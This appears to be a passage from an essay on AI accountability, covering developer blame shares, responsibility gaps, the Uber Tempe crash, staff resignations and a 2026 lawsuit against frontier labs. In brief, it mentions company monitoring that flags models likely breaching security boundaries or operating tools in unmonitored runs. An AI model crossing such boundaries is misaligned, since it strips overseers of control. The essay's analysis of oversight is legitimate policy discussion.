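*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026, weeks before the warning about Astra, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the newspaper was right, the change might have been a defensive reorganisation, but managers might also have moved the work closer to the people who build the models. An inquiry would need to establish who assessed Astra and who supervised them before calling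 the change evasion.

The proposal for common limits is harder to classify. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, suggested that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. AI companies that raced up to an agreed limit together would have the same cover from blame as the governments that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine together. But a precise limit that outsiders could check would let everyone see who had broken it. Altman and Brockman specified neither the first threshold nor how a company would pass it, so their proposal could still weaken or strengthen accountability.

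### Dividing responsibility along a chain

Each extra check on a release can reduce the developer's apparent share of responsibility. The measure from the Zurich experiment shows this effect by dividing blame according to how much each move raises the chance of a bad outcome. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a company releases a model that does great harm, after an outside evaluator has passed it and a regulator with the power to object has stayed silent. At the start, observers put the chance of release at 20 per cent. It rises to 30 per cent when the company proposes the release, to 60 per cent when the evaluator passes the model, and to 100 per cent when the regulator does not object. Of the total rise of 80 points, the company accounts for 10 (12.5 per cent), the evaluator for 30 (37.5 per cent), and the regulator for 40 (50 per cent). By this measure, the company bears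 the least responsibility, even though it built the model and profits from it.

These numbers imply certain beliefs. Let *a* be the chance that the company proposes the release, *b* the chance that the evaluator then passes the model, and *c* the chance that the regulator then lets it through. The chance at the start is *abc*, and the company's share is

*bc*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *abc*).

With *a* = 2/3, *b* = 1/2 and *c* = 3/5, the starting chance is 20 per cent and the company's share is 12.5 per cent, as above, but other beliefs give very different results.

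| What observers believed beforehand | Chance at start | After proposal | After evaluator's pass | Company's share | Evaluator's share | Regulator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original beliefs | 20% | 30% | 60% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| The company had only a one in six chance of proposing it | 5% | 30% | 60% | 26% | 32% | 42% |
| The company was certain to propose it | 30% | 30% | 60% | 0% | 43% | 57% |
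| The evaluator passes nine models in ten and the regulator never objects | 60% | 90% | 100% | 75% | 25% | 0% |

A company that everyone expects to release whatever it builds gets a share of zero, because its proposal surprises nobody. A regulator that never objects also gets zero. Both results are absurd as moral judgements. As in the Zurich game, the measure is based on what people expect, but it should be based on what they are entitled to expect. If we instead compare the company with one that never proposed the release, the starting chance is zero and the shares are 30, 30 and 40 per cent.

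In the last row, where the checks are weak, most of the responsibility returns to the company. A developer therefore can't reduce its share by hiring an auditor who passes nearly everything, if the public knows the auditor is lenient. But a new auditor has no record, so people may assume it is strict.

The illustration also leaves out the company's final decision to release the model, which it still has to make after the regulator stays silent. If the silence raised the chance of release only to 90 per cent and the company's decision added the remaining 10 points, the company's total share would double to 25 per cent. Ordinary people would probably assign it more, since the Zurich players punished delegators more heavily than the measure implied.

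### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that the makers of such machines can't predict how the machines will behave after learning from experience. On this view, it would be unjust to blame the makers for an act they couldn't have foreseen, and there would be no point in blaming the machine instead.

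Daniel Tigard replies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people have several ways of holding one another responsible, and that some still work when a machine is unpredictable. A person can owe an explanation, for example, without deserving punishment. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) take a middle position. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and people's sense of their duty to prevent harm, and argue that each needs a different remedy. Better records might let officials explain a system's decisions to the public, for instance, but would not close the gap in culpability.

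A developer's responsibility for what an AI does depends largely on how much the developer must have been able to foresee. Matthias is often right that there is a responsibility gap if the standard is foreseeing the exact act, but the gap mostly closes if, as Thompson holds, it is enough to know that harm of that kind was likely. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not previously covered all training runs and other uses in which a model could operate tools. People chose how much to monitor, and they can explain that choice to a forum even if nobody could have predicted what a particular model would do on a particular day.

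The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, who may have had little control, instead protects the system and the company behind it by taking the blame.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits this description fairly well. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking down at a phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and found that the car's built-in emergency braking did not work in self-driving mode. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez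 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, so the case mainly shows blame narrowing to one guilty person, not shifting to an innocent one.

The staff who answer alarms at AI companies could be in a similar position. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They are better protected than Vasquez was, because they have the authority to stop the model and are expected to do so when in doubt. But an engineer who wrongly dismissed an alarm would still be much easier to blame than the executives who decided how many staff would be on duty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is less exposed to this danger because the officer takes part in the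 decision itself.

### Resignations and a lawsuit

It is harder for a company to avoid blame when insiders are willing to describe how it makes decisions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), stayed, but personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent. Hubinger considered current models low-risk.

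By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). His complaint matters because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which outsiders depend on to judge a release. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, which its treatment of Astra supports.

Neither resignation forced anyone to explain a particular decision. In Bovens's terms, the departing staff gave the public information, but the public could not question the companies' executives. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff that October to leave the leading developers, but if many did, the companies would lose the people most likely to ask for the extra three weeks.

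Companies can discourage departing employees from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked them to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. It dropped the practice after the press exposed it. Anthropic's policy now forbids agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. California law protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks.

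A court can demand answers from a company in a way that a former employee can't. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

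The plaintiffs' first difficulty is showing that they are entitled to sue. California's main law on unfair competition generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, and nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe that the suit is meant to prevent. But in 2023 the state's supreme court allowed an organisation to sue because it had spent its own resources responding to the practice it was challenging, so the groups may be able to sue on the same basis. If the case goes ahead, their lawyers could demand internal documents, the same power that made Derek Lewis a threat to the Home Office.

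Using the leaders' warnings as evidence could also discourage them from giving any more. Doctors have the same reason to keep quiet if they fear that an apology will be quoted in court. A chief executive who publicly estimates the danger of a model helps the public to judge the decision to release it. If a court treated that estimate as an admission of wrongdoing, other chief executives would learn not to publish theirs.

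The groups sued five developers at once, which at least makes it harder for each to point to the others. A company can argue that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, but that argument is much weaker against an order that would stop all five. The defendants could still point to developers in China, which a San Francisco court can't stop.
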